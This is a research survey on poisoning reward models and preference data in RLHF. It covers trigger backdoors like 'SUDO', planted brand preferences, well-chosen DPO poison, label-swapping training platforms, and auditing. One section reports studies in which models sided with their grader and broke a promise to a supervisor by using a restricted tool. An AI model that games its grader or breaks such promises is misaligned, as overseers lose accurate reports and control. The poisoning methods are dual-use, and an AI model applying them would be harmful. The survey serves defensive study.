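A rise from 1% to 7% requires a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats, and even a rise from 1% to 99.6% requires no more than about 4.6. Best-of-32 selection alone can move a policy by up to log 32 − 31/32, or about 2.5 nats, so ordinary optimisation for quality would easily hide the smaller rise.

In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) later studied long reinforcement learning runs on problems with checkable answers. Accuracy rose and then dropped abruptly in Qwen and Phi models under five training recipes, two of which included a penalty for moving away from the reference model. They attribute the drop to training that concentrates nearly all the probability on a single way of solving each problem. They prove that no fixed penalty weight β rules this out, because the best strategy gets almost all the probability once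 the gap in reward between it and the second best is large enough relative to β.

The two-group formula gives the size of that gap for a planted trait. For the trait to go from 1% to 99% of responses, δ/β must be at least 9.2. The strategies that Huang and colleagues studied are ways of solving a problem, and they are defined by how training updates affect them together, so the result doesn't show that a brand preference would spread the same way. It does suggest that after a long training run, a trait may be present in nearly every response to a prompt or in almost none, depending on which strategy came to dominate.

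### Selection as a covariance

A forecast depends on what else comes with the trait, so it helps to have a measure that includes everything. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that whether optimisation increases or decreases a behaviour depends on the behaviour's covariance with the learned reward across the starting model's responses. They studied agreement with a belief that the user states in the prompt. To first order, optimisation increases this agreement if responses that agree score higher on average than responses that don't.

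For a trait that a response either has or lacks, the KL formula gives the same result. When 1/β is small, the change in the trait's share is approximately

(1/β) · p(1 − p) · (mean score with the trait − mean score without it).

Here the difference in means replaces the uplift. If branded replies also happen to be longer, and the reward model scores longer replies higher, the difference includes the bonuses for both branding and length. Shapira and colleagues found that such gaps were common in their computational experiments and shifted behaviour in every configuration they considered. At low β the average can be misleading, because the exponential in the KL formula gives most of the weight to the highest-scoring responses of each kind.

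Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, extend the idea to every step of training. Let s be a response's trait score, for example 1 if it names the brand and 0 if not, and let ω be its probability after an update divided by its probability before. The average of s after the update equals the average of ωs before it, and the average of ω is 1. The change in the trait's rate is therefore

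change = average(ωs) − average(s) = Cov(ω, s).

This is the Price equation, which the geneticist George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, uses it to describe many learning algorithms in the same terms. The equation also has a second term, the average of ω times any change in the trait score. This term is zero for anything visible in the text, because a reply that names a brand still names it after the update. It can be nonzero for traits measured inside the network, since training may change how the network represents them.

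Under the equation, the trait can spread merely because it tends to occur in responses that score well, even if the reward does not favour it. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking and compare it with Dmitry Belyaev's silver foxes. Belyaev bred them only for tameness, but within a few generations they also had floppy ears and curled tails.

The researchers first ran a simulation in which they could compute every quantity exactly. It had 512 prompts with 16 possible responses each, and ran for 2,000 GRPO updates with no KL penalty. A hidden quality determined the reward. The researchers also included a trait that had no effect on the reward, and chose how strongly it correlated with the hidden quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative. A trait that none of the possible responses had could not change in frequency.

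The second test trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic. The prompts included an answer suggested by another person, and the reward depended only on whether the model answered correctly. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in the evaluation. It didn't do this when the suggestions were right 10% or 25% of the time, or when training included no suggestions. With four options, a suggestion that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess, so following it would have earned no more reward than guessing. The sum of the covariances over the run came within 3.3 percentage points of the measured change in every condition.

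The model learned to defer to bad advice even though the reward was entirely honest, so anyone investigating a suspected poisoning cannot treat an unwanted trait in the trained policy as proof that the reward model gives it a higher score. A bonus planted for one brand could also teach the policy a promotional tone that nobody planted, and users might notice the tone first.

In the third test, the researchers tracked 15 internal features of Qwen3.5-2B-Base during 20 updates on school mathematics problems. They trained only the layers above the one they measured, so the feature scores for a given text could not change. Features that correlated positively with reward at the start generally grew, and those that correlated negatively generally shrank. Most of this change happened within three to five updates, while accuracy kept improving after that. The correlation between predicted and measured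 changes from one update to the next was 0.98.

The close agreement mainly shows that a sample of responses is enough to estimate the covariance, since the equation is true by definition. Computing ω also requires the updated policy, so the estimate explains a change that has already happened. Soubki and colleagues describe it as accounting and say that forecasting would need further assumptions about how the policy evolves. The KL formula makes one such assumption by setting ω to exp(r/β), rescaled to average 1, and treating the whole run as a single step.

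The total covariance also doesn't separate the causes of a change. A brand might spread because of a planted bonus, because branded replies are longer, or both. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The paper tests the framework on several reinforcement learning pipelines and models. It focuses mainly on misaligned behaviour, and aims to replace the mostly qualitative arguments about it with measurements. The same method would let an auditor distinguish a preference that was planted from one that spread because it was correlated with another rewarded trait.

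Rare traits make any of these estimates noisy. If a trait appears in 0.1% of responses, a sample of 1,000 contains one example on average, and the estimated covariance depends on that single response. For a suspected backdoor, the auditor should compute the covariance only on prompts that contain the candidate trigger. If the trigger occurs in 0.5% of prompts, a jump from 1% to 100% harmful answers on those prompts raises the overall rate by only about half a percentage point.

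## Judging amplification and dilution from the experiments

Rando and Tramèr corrupted a reward model by poisoning 0.5% of its comparisons, but they had to poison about 5% before PPO passed the backdoor on to the policy. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have filtered out the backdoor at lower poisoning rates. In Baumgärtner and colleagues' study, reinforcement learning seems to have amplified the planted trait, which usually at least doubled after a single round of best-of-N. However, the studies differ in many ways besides the optimiser.

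| | Rando and Tramèr | Baumgärtner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | PPO | Best-of-N, 32 responses per prompt |
| Planted behaviour | Harmful answers | Praise or criticism of a named target |
| Trigger | "SUDO" in the prompt | None |
| Base rate before optimisation | Not given as a rate | 0.3% to 14% on HH-RLHF, 31% in one attack on SHP |
| Poison in the fine-tuning data | Tested, but no general backdoor resulted even at 10% | Yes, 2.3% or 5.1% of the original data |
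| Length of optimisation | One epoch, or two in a further test | Three rounds |
| Poisoned comparisons | 0.5% to 10% | 1% or 4.6% |
| Measure of success | Average harmlessness score on 224 prompts | Share of prompts whose top response has the trait |

Part of the disagreement may come from how the researchers measured success. If the trigger doubled the share of harmful answers from 1% to 2%, it would add only about two harmful answers across 224 test prompts, too few to move an average score much. PPO may therefore have strengthened the backdoor at low poisoning rates without anyone noticing.

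PPO also had few chances to reinforce the backdoor, because few training prompts contained the trigger. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, "SUDO" appeared in about 212 prompts. If the policy wrote one response to each and 1% of these were harmful, the reward model scored about two harmful responses after the trigger over the epoch. At a poisoning rate of 5%, it scored about 21. Baumgärtner and colleagues' reward models, by contrast, favoured the target on every prompt. If 3% of a policy's responses praise the target, sampling 32 responses per prompt produces at least one such response for 62% of prompts. Their policy had also already been trained on examples of the trait in poisoned fine-tuning data.

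These differences could explain the whole gap even if PPO and best-of-N spread a rewarded trait equally well. PPO made answers longer in Wang and colleagues' attack with 5% of labels flipped, and the backdoor in *BadGPT* was no weaker in GPT-2 than in the reward model. Best-of-N failed to spread the trait in six of Baumgärtner and colleagues' 24 attacks.

None of these studies ran both optimisers from the same starting policy against the same poisoned reward model, or kept the trait fixed during reinforcement learning and varied only the trigger. Baumgärtner and colleagues always poisoned the fine-tuning data too, so their results don't show what the reward model would have done alone. To separate these causes, a researcher could plant one brand preference with and without a trigger, start from policies that name the brand in 0.1%, 1% and 10% of responses, and train each with both optimisers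 to the same KL divergence.

### Well-chosen poison in DPO

DPO trains the policy directly on the comparisons, so it can reinforce a harmful answer that the policy has never written. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, tested how much poisoned data this takes. They used the same harmlessness comparisons as Rando and Tramèr, added a trigger to some prompts, swapped the labels, and trained Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B.

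In their most effective attack, the attacker trains a clean DPO policy on the whole dataset and computes the gap between DPO's implicit scores for the two responses in each comparison. The attacker then poisons the comparisons with the largest gaps by swapping their labels. The clean policy is most certain about these pairs, so the swaps contradict it most strongly. The table gives GPT-4's average harmfulness rating, from 1 to 5, for the poisoned Llama 2 models' answers to 200 test prompts.

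| Poisoning rate | Random, 2 epochs | Chosen, 2 epochs | Random, 5 epochs | Chosen, 5 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.99 | 1.79 | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 1.99 | 2.09 | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 1.98 | 2.50 | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 2.45 | 4.18 | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 3.98 | 2.93 | 4.32 |

After five epochs of DPO, poisoning a well-chosen 0.5% of the comparisons did as much damage as poisoning a random 4%. Pathmanathan and colleagues compare the 0.5% with Rando and Tramèr's threshold for PPO and conclude that DPO is easier to poison. But much of the difference seems to come from choosing the comparisons and training on them repeatedly. With random poison, DPO needed 4% to 5%, about as much as PPO. After two epochs, the well-chosen 0.5% had almost no effect, and Rando and Tramèr never ran PPO for more than two epochs.

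Rando and Tramèr gained no consistent advantage from choosing which pairs to poison. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO resists efficient attacks because it learns the reward first and then the policy. They did not test their own selection method on PPO, so this is a guess. The PPO experiments in *GREAT*, where poisoning 1% of the comparisons was enough for the attack to work, count somewhat against this explanation.

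Few attackers could choose the comparisons this well. They would need the full dataset and need to know which model the developer plans to train, because the most useful comparisons differ from model to model. The top 0.5% of comparisons for Mistral and Gemma overlapped by 22%, while Llama 2's had almost nothing in common with either. Well-chosen poison is also easier to filter out than random poison. When the researchers removed the 10% of comparisons with the lowest training loss, they caught about 60% of the well-chosen poison but did little against random poison.

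The attack was much weaker without a trigger. The researchers had to swap the labels on a well-chosen 25% of the comparisons to match the effect of swapping a random 50%. With DPO, the attacker benefits from the lack of honest comparisons that contain the trigger, and the attack doesn't depend on how often the trigger appears in reinforcement learning prompts. Lowering β made the policy easier to poison, as expected from the KL formula.

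### PoisonBench

Fu and colleagues left the fine-tuning data clean in their DPO experiments, so the poisoned comparisons alone account for the planted behaviour. In the attack that made models mention Tesla and three other names, they used GPT-4o-mini to add the name to the preferred response with as few changes as possible.

Another of their attacks swapped labels on 5% of UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores each response separately for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. They favored pairs of similar overall quality, where a swapped label is harder to notice. The trigger lowered helpfulness by 21 to 58 points, depending on the model, but honesty by at most 12. Without a trigger, Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score was about 63.

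The choice of trigger strongly affected the results. The poisoned Llama-3-8B mentioned Tesla 6 percentage points more often than a clean model when the trigger was "What do you think?" and 97 points more often when it was "SUDO". The training algorithm mattered much less. On Llama-2-7B, the attack lowered helpfulness and harmlessness by an average of 30 points with DPO and by 28 or 29 with three related methods, including one designed for noisy labels. With IPO, a variant meant to reduce overfitting, the drop was 23 points, but the poisoned model also behaved less normally without the trigger.

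Fu and colleagues varied the poisoning rate from 0.01% to 5% and concluded that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model substantially. Their fitted equations suggest otherwise. These have the form

log f = a·r + b,

where f is how often the model mentions the name, r is the poisoning rate as a fraction, and a lies between 58 and 183. Each extra percentage point of poison multiplies the mentions by between 1.8 and 6.2, but a rate of 0.1% raises them by only 6% to 20%. The equations also break down at high rates, where some of them predict frequencies above 100%.

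*PoisonBench* has no PPO experiment, so it can't show whether a separate reward model would have blocked any of these attacks. Duan and colleagues' image experiments give a more direct comparison. The clean Stable Diffusion 3.5 never drew anime-style cats, but they appeared in 2% of pictures with GRPO and 16% with DPO. Removing the separate reward model seems to remove one barrier, because the policy no longer has to produce the trait before training can reinforce it.

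Even a policy that learns to rank responses as the attacker wants may rarely write the ones the attacker prefers, as in the DPO runs of *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*.

### The spread and consistency of the scores

Clean accuracy is a poor guide to how strongly a reward model will change a policy. In plain policy-gradient training, the average update is the covariance between a response's score and the gradient of its log-probability. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two spreads, so

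size of the average update ≤ (standard deviation of the scores) × (typical size of the gradient),

where both are measured over the policy's own responses to a prompt. If those responses all score about the same, the policy hardly changes, even if the reward model orders every test pair correctly.

Suppose a planted trait adds one point to a response's reward and the responses otherwise tie. The standard deviation of the rewards is then √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of responses with the trait. It is 0.5 when half the responses have the trait, 0.1 when 1% do, and zero when none do. Rando and Tramèr's test pairs for the reward model always included a more harmful response, but the policy might produce only refusals. A reward model that reverses nearly every test pair could give those refusals similar scores and so have little effect on the policy.

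Reward models with the same accuracy can therefore affect the same policy differently, and a single reward model can change one policy quickly and another hardly at all. An auditor can sample the starting policy's responses to a set of prompts, with and without a suspected trigger, and compare the spread of the reward model's scores. The size of the spread matters less with GRPO, which divides by it when computing advantages.

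Accuracy on ordinary pairs also misses inconsistencies that affect the policy. *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* introduced a test of similar questions with different answers, such as what RAM and ROM stand for. Reward models built from LLaMA-7B picked the answer that fitted the question only 53.6% of the time, compared with 82.8% for people. The same kind of model was 75.6% accurate on ordinary test pairs. The models scored 49.4% when the researchers instead fixed the answer and varied the question, which is less surprising because Bradley-Terry training does not make scores comparable between prompts.

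The researchers then trained two chatbots on questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. One used an ordinary reward model, and the other used one further trained on pairs of similar questions to be more consistent. Human raters preferred the chatbot with the more consistent reward model on 42% of 500 questions and the other chatbot on 31%. The preferred chatbot's answers were more useful (58% against 51%) but hardly more factual (50% against 49%). The reward models also differed in their training data, so consistency may not explain the whole improvement. The experiment still shows that a difference between reward models can affect the chatbots trained with them even when the reward models' ordinary accuracy is nearly the same.

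Later reward models also have the problem, as *Preference Instability in Reward Models* found when it reworded responses for the two Skywork models.

### Decision problems that resist poisoning

An attacker may also fail because the task itself does not allow the target behaviour. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies this in linear Markov decision processes, where a learner takes a series of actions, and the rewards and the chances of reaching each next state are linear functions of a list of features.

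The attacker watches the learner and alters individual rewards so that the learner follows a target policy in nearly every episode. The problem counts as attackable if the attacker can do this while the total size of the changes grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

To decide whether this is possible, the researchers solve a convex optimisation problem. They look for altered reward weights, within a size limit, that leave the target action's reward unchanged and make that action better than every alternative by a margin ε in each state the target policy visits. An attack can succeed with total reward changes that grow more slowly than the number of episodes exactly when the largest possible ε is above zero. The attacker then changes rewards only when the learner departs from the target policy, which happens in a shrinking share of episodes. If the largest possible ε is not above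 zero, even a standard algorithm with no special defences resists any attack whose total changes grow that slowly.

For example, suppose a problem has one state and one feature. The target action has 0.5 units of the feature and a reward of 0.4, which fixes the feature's weight at 0.8. A rival action with one unit therefore has a reward of 0.8. The attacker can't lower the rival's reward without also lowering the target's, so the largest possible ε is −0.4 and the attack is infeasible.

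This result applies only loosely to poisoned comparisons. An attacker needs to corrupt a reward model only once, and the model then distorts every later reward with no further effort from the attacker. Language models also learn their own features and may learn one that separates the target from its rivals. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested their criterion on reinforcement learning benchmarks by first learning a linear representation of each environment. Environments classed as robust under the criterion were markedly harder to poison, but the researchers caution that a guarantee for the representation may not hold for the original environment.

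### One quirk or a habit of pleasing the grader

A policy trained against a reward model that favours a brand may simply learn to name the brand, or it may learn to infer what its grader rewards and produce that. A policy of the second kind could stop naming the brand during tests and resume when it predicts that the grader will reward doing so. The evidence on which of these happens is indirect, because none of it comes from policies trained with poisoned reward models.

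Researchers use "reward-seeking" to mean the tendency to act on beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reward-seeking and reward hacking can each occur without the other. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives an example of reward-seeking without hacking, in which a model could cheat on a programming task but refrains because it expects a grader to catch it. A simple game-playing agent that circles endlessly to collect points is hacking its reward without any concept of a grader.

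*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tests for reward-seeking by changing what models believe. The researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, the grader rewards a compact way of building lists in Python while users prefer ordinary loops. In the other, the preferences are reversed. They measured reward-seeking by how far the two copies' code differed in the grader's favour.

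The grader's and users' preferences must conflict for the test to work. In early trials that stated only one preference, models inferred that other people shared it, so a change in their code did not show whose preference they were following.

The researchers applied the method to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the models sided with the grader more as training went on. Their preferences between users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law changed comparatively little.

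In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then could not finish its task without the tool. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% when they described one that rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

Training that rewards cheating also seems to strengthen the tendency. After such training, gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, showed a gap in the grader's favour of 86 percentage points, up from 33. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a shorter account of the work, reports a much smaller change for Kimi K2.5, which had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

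*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes a course project that tried to reproduce the o3 trend in Olmo 3 with the same method and did not find it. Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Its training may have been too different from o3's, or the invented documents may have changed its beliefs too little. The result doesn't refute the o3 measurements, but it is a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning generally produces reward-seekers.

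Even the o3 result does not show what a policy learns from a poisoned reward model. Researchers could test this by taking a policy that already praises a brand and training two copies, one on documents in which the grader rewards the praise and users dislike it, and the other on documents in which users like it and the grader penalizes it. If both copies kept praising the brand equally often, the habit would not depend on the grader. If only the copy with the approving grader did, a test in which the policy did not praise the brand would be weak evidence that the planted preference was gone.

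## Tracing one reward model into many policies

Merging a poisoned dataset with clean data dilutes the poison, but a developer who downloads a reward model already trained on the poisoned dataset gets its full effect. In the earlier brand example, 200 false comparisons and 400 clean ones gave the brand an uplift of 0.69 points. If a developer adds 10,000 clean comparisons that split evenly over the brand and trains a new reward model on all the data, the uplift falls to 0.04. If the developer uses the finished reward model instead, the uplift stays at 0.69, however much clean data the developer has.

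The finished reward model also applies the planted preference to text that no annotator saw. Only 200 pairs of responses have false labels, but the model adds its bonus to every branded response in every later training run.

### Five uses of the same scores

Developers often use a reward model for more than reinforcement learning. The table lists five uses. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, 2026) examines how well benchmark scores predict a reward model's performance in two of them, PPO training and picking the best of several answers.

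| Use of the reward model | What its scores decide | Where a planted preference ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring responses in reinforcement learning | Which responses become more likely | The policy |
| Filtering fine-tuning data | Which responses the next model imitates | The reference model for later training |
| Labelling or filtering comparisons | Which response counts as better | The next reward model, or a DPO policy |
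| Re-ranking answers | Which answer the user sees | The product, even if the policy is clean |
| Judging the result | Which version the developer releases | The choice between versions |

One error can enter a product by several of these paths, and the effects compound. Suppose a model names a brand in 1% of its responses, and the reward model's error makes a branded response win any selection among otherwise equally good ones. Alone, picking the best of four responses as fine-tuning data would raise the share to 3.9%, reinforcement learning with an uplift of one point and a β of 0.5 would raise it to 6.9%, and re-ranking four answers would raise it to 3.9%. If the developer does all three in that order with the same reward model, the share rises to 3.9%, then 23%, then 65%.

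The KL penalty gives less protection in such a sequence. It holds the policy close to the reference model, but the filtered data have already made the reference model more likely to name the brand.

When a reward model filters comparisons, its preference can also pass to reward models later trained on them. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assembled 40 million comparisons, mostly from public datasets, and used reward models to help decide which to keep. In one filter, they kept every comparison whose label agreed with their best reward model and sent the rest to language models for a new judgement. In another, the label had to agree with a "gold" reward model, trained only on comparisons checked by people, and with either the language models or the best reward model. About 5 million comparisons passed this second filter without new labels.

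Nothing suggests that these reward models are corrupt, but a corrupt gold model could bias the next reward model without the attacker touching any of the new data. If a brand had 200 wins and 200 defeats, and a planted bonus made the gold model reject 100 of the defeats, the effect would be the same as if an attacker had deleted them. The brand's weight in the next reward model would rise from zero to 0.69. Reversing the rejected labels instead of dropping them, which Liu and colleagues also tried, would raise the weight to 1.10. A corrupt "best" model would do less harm in this filter, because the language models could outvote it.

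### Which reward models developers share

Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, shows each model's downloads over the past month. In July 2026, LxzGordon's *URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B* had 62,006. The version of Skywork-Reward-V2 that Skywork recommends for most purposes had 50,979 in January, and *reward model deberta v3 large v2*, which dates from 2023, still had 36,122 in May. Other reward models had far fewer. Three listed in RLHFlow's *RM-Bradley-Terry* (2024) had between about 1,500 and 6,600 in March, and four newer ones from NVIDIA each had fewer than 1,000 in July.

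These figures come from different months, and automated systems may download the same file many times, so they can't be used for ranking or for counting users. But they suggest that people download finished reward models much more often than the comparisons used to train them. In March 2026, the most popular model on RLHFlow's list had 36 times as many downloads as the dataset of 700,000 comparisons listed beside it. The current version of Skywork's widely used preference dataset had only 724 downloads that month. So most people who adopt a reward model probably never look at its training data.

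Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench directly or indirectly used the same base model or had very similar training data. Much of that data goes back to the 80,000 comparisons that the same group released with *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024). Those comparisons also improved many other top-ranked reward models. According to a July 2025 company announcement, Barchart's *Skywork-Reward-V2 leading the new milestone for open-source reward models* (2025), the first-generation models and data had been downloaded over 750,000 times.

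Correcting a dataset does not change the reward models that other people have already trained on it. URM is an example. According to LxzGordon, it started from Skywork's first 8-billion-parameter reward model and was trained further, partly on the first version of Skywork's dataset. Skywork later removed 4,957 comparisons from that dataset, about 6%, because their prompts overlapped heavily with RewardBench's test prompts. URM's page still lists the uncorrected version. The overlap is a flaw in evaluation, not an attack, but poisoned comparisons could persist in the same way.

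Some developers publish which reward model they used in training. NVIDIA trained Llama 3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct with its own Llama 3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward and released both. A smaller project, *simonycl/llama-3.1-8b-instruct-armorm-iter1*, fine-tuned a Llama model on data annotated by a reward model, apparently ArmoRM, another popular open model.

Software tools can also lead developers to the same choice. SGLang, a toolkit for running models, uses a Skywork reward model as its example for the Llama family, and CAMEL-AI provides a ready-made component, *SkyworkRewardModel*, that downloads one to score messages. Companies with closed models rarely publish which reward models they use, so outsiders can't tell how many large commercial models share one.

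### Preferences inherited from the base model

Reward models can share an unwanted preference even if every comparison they are trained on is honest, because they usually start from a pretrained language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading open reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to 54 versions of the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half of which asked for the worst thing instead.

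The researchers then compared the scores of words from two lists compiled by psychologists. One list is about "agency", or individual achievement, and includes "success" and "skills". The other is about "communion", or relationships, and includes "love" and "friends". Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The ten answers that a Gemma-based model scored highest included, on average, five communion words and no agency words, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for a Llama-based model. The difference reversed when the question asked for the worst thing, so the scores depended on the question as well as the words.

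The same difference appeared in the probabilities that the Gemma and Llama language models themselves assigned to these words, even before instruction tuning. To test whether preference data would remove it, Christian and colleagues trained a small reward model from each family on the same 77,000 comparisons with the same settings. The gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped shrinking.

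More data narrowed the gap in some cases but not others. With a different dataset, the gap between Llama and Gemma became small at around 100,000 comparisons, but models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both. A large gap also remained for two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because their training method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to write text. Inherited preferences may also last because ordinary preference data contain few pairs of responses that differ in these values.

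The study tested mostly one-word answers and did not train policies with the reward models, so the size of the effect on a chatbot is unknown. But the KL formula shows why using the same family for the reference and reward models could matter. Suppose the reference model is twice as likely to produce "freedom" as "love", and a reward model from the same family scores "freedom" half a point higher. At a β of 0.5, the trained policy is about 5.4 times as likely to produce "freedom". The KL penalty can't correct this bias, because the reference model has it too.

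### How the goblin habit spread

One reward accidentally led several generations of OpenAI's models to mention goblins more often. The reward was for ChatGPT's optional Nerdy personality, which OpenAI instructed to be playful and to avoid taking itself too seriously. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its responses for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Mentions of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, but the company did not find the increases alarming.

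By March 2026, when GPT-5.4 came out, some users were complaining that "goblin" appeared in "almost every conversation", according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*. OpenAI investigated again and traced the habit to the Nerdy personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of "goblin" mentions. The word was therefore about 78 times as common per response with the personality as without it.

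The company then compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained the creature words with outputs for the same tasks that did not. This method also works for monitoring. The reward favoured the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of datasets, but that figure does not measure how many points the words added.

A third of the mentions came from responses without the personality, although the reward applied only with the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI found that, during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. If the rate doubled from 10% to 20% with the prompt, for example, it might also double from 0.1% to 0.2% without it. The KL formula treats each prompt separately, so it would predict no change without the prompt, but a real network shares its parameters across prompts.

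The habit could also spread through model outputs reused in later training. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples mentioning goblins and gremlins. Further work found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, as well as frogs, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data too late for GPT-5.5, so it added an instruction to its coding product not to talk about creatures.

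OpenAI did not repeat the training without reusing outputs, so we can't tell from its account how much of the spread came from each path. OpenAI also describes the source only as a "reward signal", which may or may not have been a reward model trained on comparisons. Still, the case is good evidence that a narrow reward can affect conversations it was not meant for, as well as later models.

The case is much weaker evidence about attackers. It doesn't show how easily an outsider could plant such a reward, because OpenAI controlled the whole pipeline and nobody had to get false labels past a reviewer, choose how strong the preference would be, or keep it secret.

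### A training platform that swaps labels

Malicious training software can corrupt a reward model even when the developer's comparisons are clean. Entezami and Naseh (2025) study a hypothetical platform that does this in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*. Such an attack could spread widely through popular RLHF tools. One open library, TRL, had more than 8 million downloads when they wrote the paper.

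The platform contains a classifier that checks whether a user's comparisons concern the attacker's chosen topic. If they do, the platform swaps the labels on some or all of the relevant comparisons. Projects on other topics train normally, so most users would have no reason to be suspicious. A developer who inspected the dataset before uploading it would also find nothing wrong.

In the experiment, the user wants to reduce hate speech and the attacker wants to prevent that. Entezami and Naseh took 6,192 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a quarter of which contained hate speech according to their classifier. They trained two small reward models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, on versions of this data with different shares of those labels swapped. The table gives the models' accuracy on ordinary test comparisons.

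| On-topic labels swapped | Share of all labels | DistilBERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 65.7% | 66.7% |
| 25% | 6.3% | 63.7% | 65.6% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 62.7% | 66.0% |
| 75% | 18.8% | 59.9% | 63.0% |
| 100% | 25% | 59.1% | 63.4% |

With a quarter of the on-topic labels swapped, accuracy falls by only one or two percentage points, which a developer could easily attribute to chance. Even the larger drops understate the damage on the target topic, because most test comparisons are probably about other subjects. If a quarter of the test comparisons were on topic and DistilBERT reversed its judgement on all of them, its overall accuracy would fall to about 58%. The measured 59% is therefore consistent with a nearly complete reversal on that topic, while GPT-2's smaller drop suggests a partial one. A developer would have to measure accuracy on each topic separately to see the attack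 clearly.

The researchers then used PPO to train GPT-2 policies of three sizes against these reward models for one epoch, and scored the policies' responses with a clean reward model. The scores shifted even when the platform had swapped only 25% of the on-topic labels. They generally fell, most clearly when the platform had swapped all the on-topic labels, but the pattern varied. The largest policy's responses mostly scored near zero, which the researchers interpret as lower quality.

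These results show that the attack can reach a policy, but they are weak evidence about its strength. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the researchers compared distributions of scores instead of counting how often the policies wrote hate speech. The smallest attack also changed about 6% of all labels, more than Rando and Tramèr needed to get a trigger into a policy. However, a malicious platform can alter any number of labels without recruiting annotators.

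### Why a corrupt judge sees success

Entezami and Naseh needed a clean reward model for scoring because the corrupt one would have rated the corrupted policies as improved. This follows from what training maximises, which is the average score minus the KL penalty. The reference model pays no penalty, so the best policy must do at least as well as the reference model's average score:

average score of the trained policy − β · KL ≥ average score of the reference model.

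The KL divergence is never negative, so the trained policy's average score can't be lower than the reference model's. This is true of any reward, including one that favours hate speech. A rise in the score shows that training optimised the reward, but not that the responses got better.

In the example with three uses of one reward model, the share of branded answers rose from 1% to 65%. With an uplift of one point per branded answer, the average score rises by 0.64 points although the answers are no better. If people find each branded answer 0.3 points worse, the average real quality falls by 0.19 points. New test prompts would not reveal this, because the reward model gives branded answers the same uplift on those prompts. A developer who uses the reward model to choose between saved versions of the policy may pick the one that names the brand most often.

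No published experiment seems to have measured this false improvement for a poisoned reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed the accidental version, in which the small reward models' scores kept rising after the gold score had started to fall.

Switching to another reward model helps only if it doesn't share the error. Sixteen of the top 20 models on RewardBench are closely related, so a developer who picks a second model from the leaderboard may well get one related to the first. A better choice would have a different base model and be trained on different comparisons. Entezami and Naseh note that even a clean reward model may miss some of what people want, and they consider a large human evaluation more reliable.

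## Testing a reward model before it is used

Developers who adopt a ready-made reward model usually judge it by its score on a public benchmark, a fixed set of prompts and responses with the best response to each prompt already chosen. The score is the share of prompts for which the reward model picks that same response. It is a fair guide to general quality, but a planted preference can leave it almost unchanged. An auditor needs tests aimed at particular traits and triggers to find such a preference.

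### What the benchmarks measure

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first benchmark for reward models. It has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. Of these, 358 test ordinary chat, 456 test harder chat with trick questions, 740 test safety, and 1,431 test reasoning, most of them about code. The worse response often has a definite fault, such as a bug. A reward model that guessed would pick the better response about 50% of the time.

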